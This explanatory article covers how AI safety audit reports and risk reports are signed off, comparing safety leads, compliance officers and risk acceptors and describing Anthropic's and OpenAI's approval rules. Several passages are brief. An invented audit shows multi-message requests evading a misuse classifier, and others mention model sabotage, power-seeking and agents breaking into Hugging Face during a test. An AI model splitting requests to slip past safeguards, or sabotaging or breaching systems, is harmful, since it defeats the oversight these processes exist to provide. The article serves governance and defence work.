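# Sign-off by several reviewers in AI safety audits: safety leads, compliance officers and accountable approval

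## What does it mean to sign off an AI safety audit?

An AI safety audit examines the measures that a developer relies on to keep its AI systems from causing harm. The audit is internal if the developer's own staff or people it hires carry it out, provided that they do not run those measures themselves. The auditors record their findings in a report, which one or more people usually sign off before the company acts on it. Signing off means that a named person or body records their approval. Some companies want at least two signatures, one from someone who can judge the technical evidence and one from someone who knows the law and the company's promises, in the hope that each will notice what the other misses.

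People use "sign-off" to mean approval of several different things. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry body's checklist for auditors of companies that train models, list several approvals that an auditor should find on file, none of which is approval of an audit report. Leadership should have signed the company's audit policy. Machine-learning leads, risk officers or others in accountable roles should have approved the plan for fixing what earlier audits found. Someone with the right role should have approved each model's promotion towards deployment.

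An audit report also differs from a risk report, in which a developer assesses the dangers of its own models and its measures against them. For a risk report, the developer has to judge how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are enough, whereas auditors compare their findings with criteria fixed beforehand. If the only criterion is the company's own documentation, a filter that stops 60 per cent of dangerous requests passes whenever 60 per cent is the documented figure, even though releasing the model may still be a bad idea. Developers have published far more about how they approve risk reports than about how anyone approves internal audit reports, so evidence about risk reports often has to serve as an imperfect substitute.

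### Where internal auditing of AI came from

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) is an early and detailed proposal for an audit that a company's own team would run before launch. Its design draws on aerospace, medical devices and finance, and has five stages. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt. In mapping, they record who worked on it and start a list of the ways it could fail. They then collect the documents that the engineers should have produced, and test the system with inputs chosen to make it fail. Finally, in reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles.

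Raji and colleagues envisaged a loose approval process. The audit team writes the final report. Leaders and product teams hear the findings, and the auditors and engineers draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The audit team and leadership can then review that plan to inform the decision to deploy. The paper names no officer who must sign. It gives two invented examples: a smile detector for photo booths, which could go ahead once the engineers had met certain conditions, and a tool for screening child abuse cases, which might be stalled or cancelled. It does not specify who would decide. Raji and colleagues also conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

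Later proposals draw more on the established auditing profession. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) outline a design for developers of the most capable models, in which a head of audit would propose a plan of work and a board would approve it. At the end of 2025, they saw little evidence that independent checks at these companies went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover how the whole organisation controls its risks.

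### The people and the three lines

Four roles matter for an approval. The safety lead is responsible for judging whether the technical evidence shows that a system is safe enough. The compliance officer judges whether the company has followed laws, policies and its public commitments. The auditor examines controls that other people run. The risk acceptor has the authority to accept residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, on the company's behalf, and answers for that decision. Titles vary widely, and in a small company one person may hold two of these roles.

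The three lines model is the usual way to place such people. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), the profession's international body, published it as a revision of the older "three lines of defense" and updated the wording in September 2024 to fit a new glossary. At the top is a governing body, normally the board, which answers to outsiders for its oversight of the organisation. Below it, management holds both first-line roles (providing the product and managing its risks) and second-line roles (expertise, monitoring and challenge on matters of risk). Internal audit, the third line, reports its findings to management and the board but answers to the board.

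The compliance officer belongs in the second line, since the IIA gives compliance with laws and regulations as an example of second-line work. The auditor is the third line by definition. The safety lead is harder to place, because one who only questions the work of the people building the AI model has a second-line role, while one who also runs the team that builds the safeguards has a first-line role as well. The IIA's framework allows this combination. A December 2020 commentary, the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, describes second-line staff who set limits and policies as "in the kitchen making sausages", and hence as part of management. By that reasoning, a safety lead who chose the pass mark for a safeguard is also part of management.

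Risk acceptors also belong to management, because under the model the first line is responsible for managing risk. The board decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take, so on a natural reading the board itself accepts or refuses any risk beyond that amount. Auditors cannot accept risk under the model. According to the IIA, they protect their independence by making no management decisions, including decisions about risk, and by not giving assurance on anything they run or have recently run.

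The IIA now states that all the roles in the three lines operate at the same time, so the lines are not a sequence in which each signs a document in turn. Critics of the older scheme complained that it suggested such a sequence. The model is a professional body's advice on dividing up duties, not a law, and it does not come with evidence that companies which follow it have fewer accidents.

### An invented audit of misuse safeguards

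Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is good at computer security work and so could also help someone break into computers. The company's published safety policy describes two safeguards against misuse. The first is a classifier, a second, smaller model that scans the conversation and, according to the policy, blocks at least 95 per cent of requests that would help an attacker. The second is a review by a member of staff, within 24 hours, of any conversation the classifier marks as serious.

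The internal audit team checks whether these safeguards work as documented. Gomez and colleagues include such an audit in their sample plan and say it should examine both whether a control is well designed for the risk and whether it works in practice. To judge whether it works in practice, the auditors need test results, production figures and records of people who bypassed the classifier. A team that cannot get this technical material can still judge parts of the design, but it should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

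In this case the auditors get access. They send the classifier 600 requests that they believe the policy forbids. Of these, 400 are single messages and 200 are each spread over several messages so that no one message looks alarming. The classifier blocks 388 of the single-message requests and 164 of the others, or 92 per cent overall. The auditors also pull 50 serious alerts from the logs and find that staff looked at 41 in time. They write up both shortfalls as draft findings.

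Between this draft and the release lie five acts, each of which somebody might call signing off.

| Act | What the person states | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a draft | I have read this version and commented on it | Whether the authors took up the comments |
| Confirming facts | The figures and descriptions are correct | Whether the conclusion is fair |
| Approving the report | The evidence supports the findings, and the report can go out | Whether the risk is tolerable |
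| Accepting residual risk | The company will run the remaining risk on these terms, and I answer for that | Whether and when to release |
| Authorising release | The model may go to users | Whether the underlying tests were sound, which this person takes from others |

The safety lead reviews the draft and objects to the headline figure of 92 per cent, because it depends on the auditors' choice to make a third of the requests multi-message. A different mix would have changed the figure. The auditors agree to print separate rates for single-message and multi-message requests. They could have refused and given their reasons, since a reviewer's comments are not binding.

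Next, the engineers who run the classifier check the facts. They point out that ten of the multi-message requests asked for things the policy permits, so the classifier was right to let them through. The auditors check these and remove all ten. The rate for multi-message requests rises from 82 to 86 per cent and the overall rate to just under 94, still short of 95. The engineers confirm the new numbers, but their manager writes in the response that the "high" risk rating is too harsh. The response also commits the team to retraining the classifier within six weeks and names the head of safeguards engineering as the owner of the task. The sample finding that Gomez and colleagues print, about conversation logs that a company had deleted before investigators could use them, also has places for management's response and an owner.

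The head of internal audit then approves the report. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), an internal auditor, either the head of audit or a delegate, reviews and approves an audit's final communication. Whether a safety lead or compliance officer may also approve it is disputed. In the invented company, those two sign a separate sheet. The safety lead states that the tests measured the right thing, and the compliance officer notes that the published claim of 95 per cent is not currently true and that the company must correct it before release. All three sign even though the report's conclusion is "unsatisfactory", because approving a report does not mean approving of what it describes. The head of audit could not have softened the result to win a signature, because the IIA forbids auditors to conceal or omit findings.

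The release is two weeks away, and the repair will take six weeks. Until the repair is done, about one in seven multi-message attempts will get through if attackers behave as the auditors did, but nobody knows whether they will. The company could wait, release to fewer people, or accept the risk as it stands. The board has delegated decisions of this size to the chief executive, who accepts the risk for the six weeks on condition that only existing business customers get the model and that staff clear serious alerts the same day. The one-page written acceptance includes the conditions, an end date and the chief executive's name. The chief executive used the audit report to make this decision, but another executive could have read the same report and decided to wait.

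Last, the head of product authorises the release, after settling matters that no safety audit covers, such as server capacity and customer contracts, and making sure that the chief executive's two conditions are in force. It is easy to forget to check that the model being released is the one the auditors tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors compare the two versions cryptographically. They also expect assurance about a model's behaviour to become outdated faster than assurance about access controls or board procedures, because people keep finding new ways round the safeguards, which makes an approval given in March weak evidence about the same classifier in July.

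In many firms one executive would both accept the risk and authorise the release, perhaps in a single meeting. Recording the two decisions separately is still useful, because if the company later postpones the launch for commercial reasons or offers the model to the general public, anyone can see what risk the executive accepted and for which customers.

### Doing the task and answering for the outcome

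Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it, while accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome, and delegating the work does not transfer it. The IIA makes this distinction for heads of audit, who may delegate certain responsibilities for their team's professional conduct but remain accountable for it. Raji and colleagues, by contrast, defined accountability as being "responsible or answerable for a system", which combines the two. Separating them is more useful for approvals. An engineer is responsible for retraining the classifier, the head of safeguards engineering is accountable for having it done in six weeks, and the chief executive is accountable for what happens in the meantime.

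If an employee of one of the business customers spreads a request over a dozen messages in the fourth week and obtains a working attack, the auditors can show that they reported the weakness. The safety lead can show that the tests were the right ones, and the head of product can show that both conditions were in force on the day of release. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Extra signatures can make it worse, because each signatory can point to the narrower thing they approved. How several people can share an approval while someone remains answerable for it is disputed. The invented case is fairly simple because the chief executive's page shows that one person agreed to this particular risk for these particular weeks. If the company had kept only the audit report and its cover sheet, it would have three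 signatures but no record that anyone had decided to run the risk.

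## What do a safety lead and a compliance officer each vouch for?

In the invented audit, the safety lead stated that the tests measured the right thing, and the compliance officer stated that the company's published figure was wrong. Neither was well placed to make the other's statement, because their jobs rely on different evidence and training.

| | Safety lead | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|
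| Question | Is the system safe enough for this use? | Has the company kept to its obligations and public commitments? |
| Evidence needed | Test results, attempted attacks, logs from live use, reasons to think the tests resemble real use | The wording of each obligation, dated records, approvals, contracts |
| Typical training | Machine learning, computer security or another technical field | Law, audit or regulatory work |
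| Typical reporting line | Head of research or technology | Chief compliance officer or chief legal officer |
| Incentives | Wants the safeguards to look good; works beside people who want to release | Wants to avoid breaches that outsiders could prove; faces pressure to find a reading that permits the launch |
| Characteristic blind spot | Obligations with no obvious bearing on danger | Dangers that no obligation covers |

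The rows on training and incentives are generalisations, since companies vary. Much of a compliance officer's evidence is on paper, so someone can assess it without running the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, for instance, tells auditors to look for licences for training data, contracts with data suppliers and a process for keeping up with changes in the law.

The reporting line for compliance follows Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), an early attempt to apply the three lines model to AI companies. Schuett put a legal and compliance team in the second line if it only advises, and in the first if it is responsible for making the company comply. He wrote that technical safety teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he suggested that companies should arguably avoid giving them second-line duties. Leading developers began publishing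 their safety frameworks in 2023, so his description may not fit today's teams. Still, a company that asks a safety researcher to sign as a challenger should check that the researcher sees the job that way.

### Two findings that divide them

Suppose the company's policy requires a test of the model's hacking skills before each major release, and allows the release if the model completes fewer than 10 of 40 tasks. The team ran the test on time, the model completed 6 tasks and the records are in order, so the compliance officer has no objection. The safety lead notices that the testers gave the model only a chat window, whereas customers will be able to let it run code and retry when it fails. The auditors repeat the test under those conditions, and the model completes 17 tasks. The original test still satisfies the policy's wording, which doesn't specify tools, but it underestimated what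 customers could do with the model.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, noted that people often cannot tell how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world. He suggested that auditors try to predict later test results from an early set, which would help decision-makers judge how far to trust the tests.

In the second finding, it is the compliance officer who objects. The company tells its users that it deletes conversations after 30 days. Its safety engineers have been keeping suspicious conversations for 90 days, and have caught two attackers who spread their requests over seven weeks. The safety lead regards this as a safeguard working better than planned. The compliance officer sees a broken promise to users and possibly a breach of data protection law. Gomez and colleagues describe the reverse case in their sample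 finding about deleted logs. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days, and management's response is subject to legal review.

The safety lead and the compliance officer are both right in both cases. For the hacking test, the company needs a better test and a tighter policy. For the logs, it could delete them sooner or change what it tells users, though a lawyer may have to say whether the second option is allowed.

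The hacking test also shows why auditors should assess a company's criterion before adopting it. According to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which compares the institute's new audit standards with the 2017 ones, auditors must assess whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria. They must use those criteria if they are adequate and otherwise replace them through discussion with the board or senior management. A pass mark of 10 tasks with no mention of tools looks inadequate, and the safety lead is probably the best person to explain why, ideally while the auditors are still planning.

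### When the reviewer's own work is under audit

The people who know a safeguard best are usually the people who built it. If the safety lead designed the misuse classifier, the finding that it misses about one multi-message attempt in seven is also a finding about the safety lead's work. A compliance officer who wrote the policy has a similar problem. Suppose the policy requires staff to look at serious alerts "within 24 hours", and they look at a Saturday alert on Monday morning. The officer may remember that everyone meant working hours and pass the delay, although no outside reader would.

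Schuett argued that researchers and engineers who evaluate their own models want to release them quickly, and may play down worrying results without realising it. The pressure grows if the company has committed to pausing when its safeguards are inadequate, because a pause would be extremely expensive. Everyone involved then has a reason to find the safeguards adequate, and may end up treating the assessment as a formality. Schuett wanted internal auditors to attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, to challenge slanted interpretations and to interview the people involved. His argument rests on incentives rather than on documented cases of evaluators judging their own models too leniently.

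Companies can reduce the conflict by having a separate team test the model with prompts that the developers have never seen. Gomez and colleagues also want a cooling-off period when someone moves from a safety team into internal audit, before that person audits controls they recently helped to design. This protects the audit team's independence, but it doesn't address a safety lead who stays in the role and signs as a reviewer. The simplest arrangement in that case is for the safety lead to confirm the facts and another technical specialist to judge adequacy. If no other specialist is available, the signature should at least carry a note that the signatory designed the control. Without the note, the chief executive in the invented case could not know how much weight to give the statement that the tests measured the right thing.

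### Who approves the report, and what management can do about it

The IIA's current standards let managers contribute to an audit but not veto it. The standards took effect on 9 January 2025, a year after publication, according to the IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) page. The head of audit approves the final report and decides who receives it, and may delegate both duties to other internal auditors. A safety lead or compliance officer who works for management therefore cannot take over the approval.

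Auditors consult managers earlier. The IIA requires auditors to work with managers to identify root causes where possible, and to evaluate how serious each problem is. Auditors must also discuss their recommendations with whoever manages the activity. If the two sides still disagree at the end, they must try to reach an understanding through discussion. If that fails, the auditors need not change any of the results without a valid reason, and must follow a set method that lets both sides explain their positions.

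A safety lead who thinks a finding is too harsh can thus get the objection heard but cannot remove the finding. A company should therefore be careful about requiring the safety lead and the compliance officer to sign an audit report before it goes out, because a person whose work is under audit could then block the report by not signing. The invented company avoided this by putting the two officers' statements on a separate sheet. It could also have asked them to sign management's response, which is management's own document.

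Two other requirements help in technical disputes. Auditors must document their evidence well enough that another competent person could repeat the work and get the same results, so the company can bring in a second specialist instead of arguing about the first one's motives. If a significant error is found after the report goes out, the head of audit must promptly send a correction to everyone who received it. If the engineers had discovered the ten wrongly classified requests a week later, the chief executive might have been entitled to new figures, depending on what the board had agreed to count as significant.

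Managers may also agree with every finding but still accept more risk than the board wants. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton's summary of the standards lists a duty for the head of audit to agree with the board beforehand on how to document and communicate such decisions. In the invented case, the board had delegated the decision to the chief executive. If the risk had exceeded that delegation, the head of audit would have had to make sure the board knew, but could not have cancelled the launch.

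The board does have that power, and Schuett pointed out that it can even replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. But non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. With a release two weeks away, a warning helps only if it reaches the directors quickly and they are willing to meet.

### Designing an internal audit function for an AI company

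Schuett was among the first to argue, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, that internal auditors could check how an AI developer manages its risks as a whole. In his 2022 paper he observed that big technology companies already had internal auditors, who often neglected the risks of AI to society, while medium-sized research laboratories usually had no such team. The companies needed to teach their auditors about AI, and the laboratories needed to create a team or at least give one person the job.

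The later paper, which Schuett revised in 2024, explains what the board gains from auditing. A chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is running, and the head of audit reports how far the board can trust that account. The safety lead and the compliance officer are in much the same position as the risk officer, since somebody else should check their claims. Schuett expected drawbacks, because auditors slow things down, senior managers find informal ways to influence them, and few people understand both AI and auditing. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, and he thought auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argued that such a delay could benefit both the company and society.

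Schuett left open how to set up such a team in practice. Gomez and colleagues divide this question into four choices.

The first decision is what to audit. Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, can use ordinary IT auditing skills. They can show whether the company would notice a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed. Governance audits examine who makes decisions and on what information. They are the cheapest, but a company can have good paperwork and bad technical controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known weaknesses unpatched before a major breach. If a company audited only its governance, its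 compliance officer would have plenty to assess, but its safety lead would have very little.

A company can staff its audits with employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, which must share sensitive material with it. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call in outside specialists. This arrangement requires more coordination, including agreement about who is responsible for each finding.

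How often to audit is harder to decide. Companies commonly audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models have been appearing roughly every 110 days, so three could be released before the next audit. More frequent audits would take more time from the engineers who run the safeguards. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days of work to one audit of a safety classifier. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for matters that change slowly, such as board oversight, audit the riskiest areas more often after serious incidents, and automate checks on systems where possible. They also describe rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance.

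The last choice is what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies are fairly harmless to share, but they show only what the company intends, so auditors need interviews and incident records to learn what people do. To check a model or a security system properly, they also need logs, test results and sometimes the model's weights. These are the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and a thief could use them to run it without safeguards. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting how long auditors have access and how much they see, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing group, inspect the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If limits on technical material are tight, the safety lead loses the most important evidence, while the compliance officer can still do much of the job from documents.

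These comparisons are reasoned from practice elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues do not report a trial at an AI developer, and they leave the best staffing arrangement as a question for further research.

### One officer or two?

A company could give both jobs to the same person, as Anthropic has partly done with its Responsible Scaling Officer. Decisions would be faster, and it would be clear who is responsible for them. In the dispute about conversation logs, one officer could weigh the two attackers against the promise to users and decide in an afternoon.

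Two officers can also leave something unchecked without either noticing. In the hacking test, the compliance officer might assume that the safety lead had approved the test's design, while the safety lead assumed that the policy dictated it. Schuett warned that splitting responsibility for AI risk between executives can dilute it, and he reported a common complaint about the three lines model that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". His warning concerned the executives who run research and products, but it applies fairly well here.

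But a single officer can trade one duty off against the other without anyone noticing. An officer who knows that the model completed 17 tasks with tools, but that the official result of 6 satisfies the policy, can easily keep the launch date by relying on the official result. With two officers, at least one has no reason to treat that result as settling the matter. Two officers can also cover more expertise, since few people can both judge a test of hacking skills and interpret a data protection statute. An officer who is strong in one field will probably rely on it when time is short. Schuett accepted that overlapping work wastes effort, but for catastrophic risks he preferred too much coverage to a gap.

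The argument for a single owner is strongest for the decision to accept a risk. The risk acceptor already makes that decision, and can first hear from two people who disagree. For a large developer whose models could do serious harm, it therefore seems better to keep the safety lead and compliance officer separate than to merge their posts, provided that both opinions reach the risk acceptor unedited. A start-up with twelve employees may have to combine the posts. It can still ask its one officer to answer the two questions separately in writing, and pay an outside specialist to check the answer that the officer is less qualified to give.

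There is little evidence for any such division of duties. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, three-quarters of the internal auditors who responded said that their organisation followed the three lines model, but in 2022 he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. This may be because the auditors fixed something or because their visit reassured the managers.

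Neither arrangement does much good if the officers cannot delay a release. Schuett relayed criticisms of the model from banking, where second-line staff were often too close to the people making the profits and lacked the skills to challenge them. Such staff may also see only what the first line chooses to show them. In industries where compliance officers are personally liable, that liability can strengthen their resolve, but it does not give them information or authority they lack. For the signatures to count, a company has to block any release that lacks them and let both officers reach the board without going through the head of product.

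More junior staff also need a way to raise concerns. Schuett imagined an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He proposed internal audit as a confidential contact because it is separate from management and could take the case to the board. Gomez and colleagues list a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-offs as a reason for an unscheduled audit. If that audit takes the usual six to eight weeks and the company does not suspend the release during it, customers will have been using the model for more than a month before the auditors report.

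## How do AI developers approve their own safety reports?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for approving their own assessments of dangerous models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer approve each report. At OpenAI, a committee advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. These rules are for risk reports and releases, not internal audits.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

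Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons or sabotages its assigned work. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that only its own staff use. Each report contains test results, a description of the safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify that risk. Anyone who approves a report therefore also endorses a decision about the remaining risk.

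Anthropic's specialists carry out the assessment and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the report in response but don't have to.

The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal comments, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

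Sending the comments along with the report is a useful protection, because executives who received only the final draft might never learn that anyone had objected. Suppose a colleague objects, as the safety lead did in the invented hacking test, that the testers gave the model no tools. The drafters can leave the result as it is, but both executives will see the objection before they decide, and the directors will see it afterwards.

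The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two executives. Since it gives the decision to both, either can presumably withhold approval. But the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs, so the officer may find it harder than the chief executive to sustain a refusal.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so the report isn't a launch approval either. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to do so. The steps above apply to Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't specify who must criticise or approve these shorter analyses. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy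 a model. The next Risk Report must discuss whether certain past decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable.

### When the board, the trust and outsiders must be involved

Anthropic's board and trust normally hear about an approval after the executives have given it. But they must approve the report themselves if marginal risk plays a major role in the company's case for going ahead, meaning the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models create anyway.

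For example, Anthropic might find that a model gives real help to people making a biological weapon, while two competitors already sell models that give the same help. Withdrawing the model would cost Anthropic money and might protect nobody. But each of the three companies could make the same argument about the other two, and then none of them would withdraw anything. It seems sensible to ask people outside management to agree before the company relies on this argument. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the officer may end up judging whether the two executives' approval is enough.

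Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version has significant redactions. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself judges whether a model qualifies. Redactions are significant if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each make that judgement.

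This rule therefore doesn't require outside review of a heavily redacted report on a less capable model. The trust can still request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained both powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

The outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. They see nearly all of the report, comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions, and may publish concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so in an ordinary case their verdict could arrive more than five weeks after the executives' decision. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing outside review before the board and trust consider a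 report. For now, the reviewers can put public pressure on the company to change course, but they cannot delay a release.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. This review doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were good. The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, under an earlier version of the policy, included finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought that neither had created much risk. A procedural reviewer can find the late tests by checking dates, but finding the weak ones takes someone who understands how to test a model.

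### The Responsible Scaling Officer

One officer at Anthropic is responsible for implementing the policy and making sure it has enough resources. This officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves relevant model releases, checks major contracts against it and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. The officer does much of the work of both a safety lead and a compliance officer, and also shares in the decision to accept the risk.

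This arrangement risks making the officer judge complaints about their own decisions. Suppose the officer decides that a test without tools satisfies the policy and approves a release on that basis. An engineer later reports that the test broke the policy. If the report goes to the officer, they will be investigating a question they have already decided.

To address this, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and requires that they have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, including those that turn out to be unfounded. In early 2026, Anthropic also revised its reporting rules to add more channels and let employees make informal enquiries.

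These protections work best when the person complaining knows that the officer is involved. The engineer in the example might not know who approved the test, and might send the officer a report saying only that the testing team had done a poor job. The board would then receive a quarterly update based on an investigation that the officer had run. A fairly simple fix would be to require anyone who took part in a decision to hand complaints about it to someone else.

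Other employees provide a further check, since at least 200 of them must receive the complete report. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular clearance. They now get a version with minimal redactions, because the company wanted to restrict some highly sensitive information as it grew. Many employees can still criticize the full report, though none of them has a vote. The officer cannot change the policy alone, because the board must approve any change in consultation with the trust.

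### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions more sharply. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability could make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one with "Critical" ability could open a new route. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

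The Safety Advisory Group receives two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the results of tests on the model. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen and the safeguards against each, with an assessment of how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

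Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk and whether to deploy, two decisions that the invented company kept separate.

OpenAI states that its leaders may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its view. If the group asked for two more weeks of testing, the chief executive could release the model the next morning without breaking this rule. The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

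OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, to one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who has recommended delay three times in a year must then be reappointed by the person whose launches were delayed. Longer terms, or appointment by the board, would make it easier for members to give unwelcome advice, but short terms bring in people who have not spent years defending the same tests.

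OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of making clear who answers for the decision. A chief executive who overrules the group cannot plausibly claim that the group decided. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major deployments, but it does not specifically promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might not learn that the chief executive had rejected it.

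OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has access to the process and can demand reports from management. How much a reversal helps depends on how quickly the board acts. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack that someone carried out with the model before the directors met.

The two companies also treat marginal risk differently. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but they don't require prior board approval, whereas Anthropic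 needs two bodies outside management to agree to an argument based on marginal risk.

### Legal and compliance staff at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It gives legal and compliance staff a larger role than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new one refers readers to it for details of who approves deployments.

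Under the new framework, OpenAI conducts continuing legal and compliance reviews to make sure that its risk management follows its own rules. Those who may propose changes to the framework include the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and the chief information security officer. The legal department runs the process for making changes, and OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. The company must assess the framework at least once a year.

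For each covered model, OpenAI must record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Staff can use those conditions to decide when to reopen an approval. The record draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where appropriate, on outside experts.

The framework does not require the chief compliance officer to approve that record or a particular release. Compliance staff check that the process works as promised, while the Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous the model is. A compliance officer who noticed that a planned release would break a promise to users could raise it in a legal review. The framework does not require OpenAI to delay the release until the officer gets an answer, though OpenAI may well have internal rules that do.

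### What has changed since August 2026

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*).

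The two accounts may describe similar arrangements. The newspaper reported that senior staff had moved to other teams to handle particular dangers, and OpenAI's statement is compatible with specialists working in separate groups under one head. For approvals, it matters more whether somebody still compares the evidence across the three dangers before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group. The spokesperson did not make that clear and did not mention a head of preparedness, a post listed in the May framework.

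OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra, a model close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document largely dating from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more cautiously, as an effort to "evolve" the framework.

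It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the new version of its framework, so the rules above on the Safety Advisory Group may be out of date. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

Version 2 also focuses on deployment, although it covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally and allows for earlier checks when a model might cause severe harm during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did so during a test, so an approval at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

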